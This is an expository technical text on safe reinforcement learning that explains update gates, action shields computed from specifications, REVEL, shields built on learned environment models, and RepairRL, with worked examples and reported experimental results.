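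A gate also protects only what its specification covers. If the delivery robot's specification limits crashes but doesn't mention fire doors, a policy that parks the robot in front of one will pass. This can be more serious than a fault in a fixed policy, because if blocking the door earns more reward, the learner will keep updating its policy to block it more often, and every update will pass. Ma and Wu's gate has a similar gap. It keeps reference policies for a limited number of old tasks, and when the developer drops one of these policies to make room, the robot may forget the corresponding task.

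A gate that checks only new weights misses changes in an agent's memory. The developer could also check each new memory entry before it takes effect, but an agent may write to its memory many times a minute, faster than most verifiers can finish a check. Checking each action just before the agent carries it out would cover changes in behavior from any cause, including memory.

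## Filtering actions so that any policy is safe

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. If the shield is correct, the agent takes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, so safety doesn't depend on which policies the learner can reach. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield before learning starts, from a specification and a rough model of the environment.

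### Computing the states to stay in

Blocking the actions that lead straight to a bad state is not enough, because the agent may already be unable to avoid it several steps earlier. Take a robot on this grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| B | floor | belt | belt | pit |

On a floor square, the robot can try to move up, down, left or right, but walls stop it. On a belt square, the conveyor belt carries the robot one square to the right whatever it does.

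The program starts with W₀, the set of all squares except the pit, and repeats this step until nothing changes:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some action in s keeps every possible next state in Wₖ}

The first round removes B3, because every action there ends in the pit. The second removes B2, because every action there ends in B3. The third removes nothing, so the result is W = {A1, A2, A3, A4, B1}. SafeAdapt needs the same relabelling when a crash can become unavoidable, but here the result restricts actions instead of weights.

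The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in W. It therefore blocks "down" in A2, A3 and A4, and "right" in B1. A filter that checked only one step ahead would block "down" in A4 alone, so a robot could step down from A2 and would be in the pit two steps later.

Every state in W has at least one allowed action, because the program removes any state without one, so a robot that starts in W never leaves it. In the coupled system, the set of all triples (s, θ, m) with s in W is an invariant for every learning rule and every data source. This set doesn't restrict θ or m, so the verifier doesn't have to consider them. The computation covers only eight squares, even if the robot's policy is a network with 10⁹³⁴ possible weight settings.

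The same calculation for the corridor robot keeps positions 1, 2 and 3, because at position 3 policy B moves away from the pit. The shield would let the robot alternate between its policies and would replace only policy A's step into the pit.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields block no more than necessary. If a shield blocks an action, then in at least one environment consistent with the model, taking that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

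### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterward, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. Replacing actions works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

When the shield replaces an action, the learner updates its estimate for the replacement. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider assigning either a penalty or the same reward as the replacement. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

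One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. Computing this shield took less than a second. The learner had to save energy, which the shield's model leaves out. It found the best policy sooner with the shield than without it. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

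### What a shield requires

The model must include every transition that can happen. If B1 is also on the belt but the model lists it as floor, the shield lets the robot step down from A1, and the robot ends up in the pit. If the model instead lists a floor square as belt, the robot only loses the use of that square. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that, for specifications that only forbid bad states, a model with extra transitions still gives a valid shield, regardless of the transition probabilities.

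Probabilities do matter if the specification tolerates some risk. A shield that allows no risk would never let the delivery robot move fast. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses shields that allow an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with a high enough probability, such as 95 per cent. This would also block every fast step, because each has a 10 per cent risk. A robot that moves fast a third of the time would stay within its limit of 5 per cent per trip, but the shield cannot approve that mixture because it judges each action separately.

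These shields can also be too lenient, because they ignore the risk the agent has already taken and anything more than h steps ahead. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of runs, the same rate as without a shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the final policy was never unsafe.

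The specification must be a condition on states. A rule about history, such as the three-second rule for the valve, can be written this way if the shield stores the relevant history in its state. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so developers include only the variables the specification requires. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the video game Seaquest uses a submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, while the agent learns from full screen images.

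When the state is hidden, the shield has to track the set of states the agent could be in. If the grid robot can't tell A1 from A2, the shield must block "down", which is safe only in A1. Even if every possible state is in W, there may be no safe action. Suppose the robot must move left or right and there is a pit on one side, but it doesn't know which. Each case has a safe action, but no action is safe in both. The computation therefore runs over sets of states, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets.

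Carr and colleagues note that finding a safe policy in this setting is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is decidable, unlike the general POMDP problem with a risk threshold, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) reports a method that scales to billions of such sets, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines smaller shields that limit how large the sets can become.

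### REVEL: a network with a simple policy behind it

Continuous states can't be listed one by one, and verifying a neural policy after every update is too slow. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, report that the best available tools could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Their system, REVEL, pairs a network f with a simple policy g made of linear pieces. A verifier proves g safe by finding an invariant φ. In each state s, the agent then follows this rule:

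if every state that f(s) could lead to is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

Either way the agent stays in φ, so training can change f freely. But φ comes from g, and an overly cautious g confines the network to a small region. REVEL therefore improves g as well, by repeating three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate g.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the filter in place.
3. Fit a new g to the combined policy, using only linear pieces that the verifier can prove safe, and compute a new φ.

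As with Lechner and colleagues' boxes, the agent should switch to the new φ only between runs.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten control tasks with DDPG, a standard algorithm that they gave a penalty for violations, and CPO, which is designed to limit violations. Each of these two violated the specification in eight of the ten tasks. The table shows the average number of violations per training run in five of them:

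| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

REVEL's proof rules out violations if its model of the worst case is correct, and Anderson and colleagues built that model by hand for each task. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks and beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. Its main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. Excluding two simple tasks, computing shields took 87 per cent of the training time. In the slowest case this took about 7.7 hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network.

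### A safe system with an unsafe policy

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may hide the fact that a policy is no longer safe without it. This can easily happen if a rejected action earns the same reward as its replacement. Suppose the grid robot proposes "down" in A3 and the shield moves it right instead. If moving right earns a high reward, the robot learns to propose "down". Nobody notices until someone switches off the shield and the robot steps onto the belt.

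The guarantee covers the policy and the shield together, not the policy alone, so it holds however bad the policy becomes. This answers the objection as long as the shield stays on and the shield's model is right. But a developer who wants to reuse the policy elsewhere, or who doubts the model, has only the policy to rely on.

Good performance is not evidence that a policy is safe without its shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept violating its specification throughout training. Carr and colleagues gradually switched off the shield after training and report that their agents remained safe, but this experimental result is not a guarantee. A developer can at least record how often the shield intervenes and periodically run a model checker on the frozen policy without the shield. A rising rate of interventions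 would reveal forgetting that the shield otherwise hides.

### When the shield's model is learned

If the shield's model comes from the agent's own data, the learner has a second set of parameters, μ, which describe the environment. The safe set W now depends on μ, so the verifier can no longer ignore everything the learner stores. The policy's parameters θ are still unrestricted, but the invariant becomes

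{(s, θ, μ) : s ∈ W(μ), and μ allows for everything the real environment can do}

An update to μ can break this invariant by ruling out something that can happen. It can also do so by removing the current state from W. For example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second with an estimated braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared needs 1,000 metres to stop. If new data lower the estimate to 0.5, it needs 1,600 metres. A train 1,200 metres from the point where it must stop was in W before the update and is outside it afterwards, although its position and speed haven't changed.

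Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* by using bounds instead of estimates. Their shield begins with a cautious lower bound on the braking rate and replaces it only with a tighter one. The designer must also prove that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. Similarly, in Fulton and Platzer's method, discarding a contradicted model can add permitted actions but never remove them. Because measurements are noisy, Feng and colleagues' bounds are correct only with high probability, so the safety guarantee is also probabilistic.

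*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu) presents VELM, which learns equations for the environment and adds an error margin large enough to cover every prediction error so far. It then fits a simple controller to the neural policy, proves this controller safe in the learned model, and keeps the network within the states the controller can reach. If the real next state falls outside the predicted range with probability below δ at every step, the agent is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, this lower bound is only about 82 per cent. A new policy may also visit states where data are scarce and the margin is too small. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) sets aside data to certify its safe set.

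In practice VELM did much better than this bound. On ten benchmarks it had almost no violations after its first policy, which has to run unshielded because there is no model yet. It took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that looks only a few steps ahead in a simplified neural model. VELM also usually intervened less. In balancing a pole on a cart, its shield replaced 12 per cent of actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE. In a model of a molecular network, however, VELM replaced 49 per cent of actions and earned less reward than an unshielded learner.

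A shield can also keep the agent from learning what would improve the shield. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the agent knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities. A cautious shield blocks both dangerous actions and actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent never finds out which of the rarely tried ones are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5 per cent of steps when it explores, and they accept some violations.

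In a task with a gravity well, this shield reduced the share of unsafe runs under the final policy from 99.2 per cent to about 4 per cent. In an aircraft task, however, the share was 8.3 per cent, above the shield's risk threshold of 5 per cent. The agent had found a mediocre route early and had more data about it, so the worst-case estimates made it look safer than unexplored routes, and the shield kept the agent on it.

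### Shields that repair their assumptions

Better estimates don't help if the structure of the model is wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents RepairRL, which monitors the environment for events that the shield's assumptions rule out. When one occurs, RepairRL pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions to allow the event. If no shield can meet the requirements under the new assumptions, it weakens the requirements too. It then computes a new shield.

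In one test, a mine pump had to run after high water and stay off after methane. The original shield relied on the assumption that the two never occur together. When they did, a fixed shield for both requirements had no allowed action left and failed in deployment. RepairRL changed the first requirement so that the pump has to run only if there is no methane, and it met the repaired specification in every run. In Seaquest, RepairRL also handled oxygen that ran out faster than the shield's assumptions allowed. CPO kept the submarine supplied with oxygen too, but earned a reward of 20 compared with RepairRL's 59.

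Georgescu and colleagues prove that the current state is always in the new shield's safe set, so the agent has an allowed action after every repair. But the old guarantee may already have failed by the time the monitor detects the event, so the repair can't help if the first unexpected event is fatal. The new guarantee can also be weaker than the one the developer originally asked for. After the repair in the mine, leaving the pump off during high water no longer counts as a violation if methane is present.
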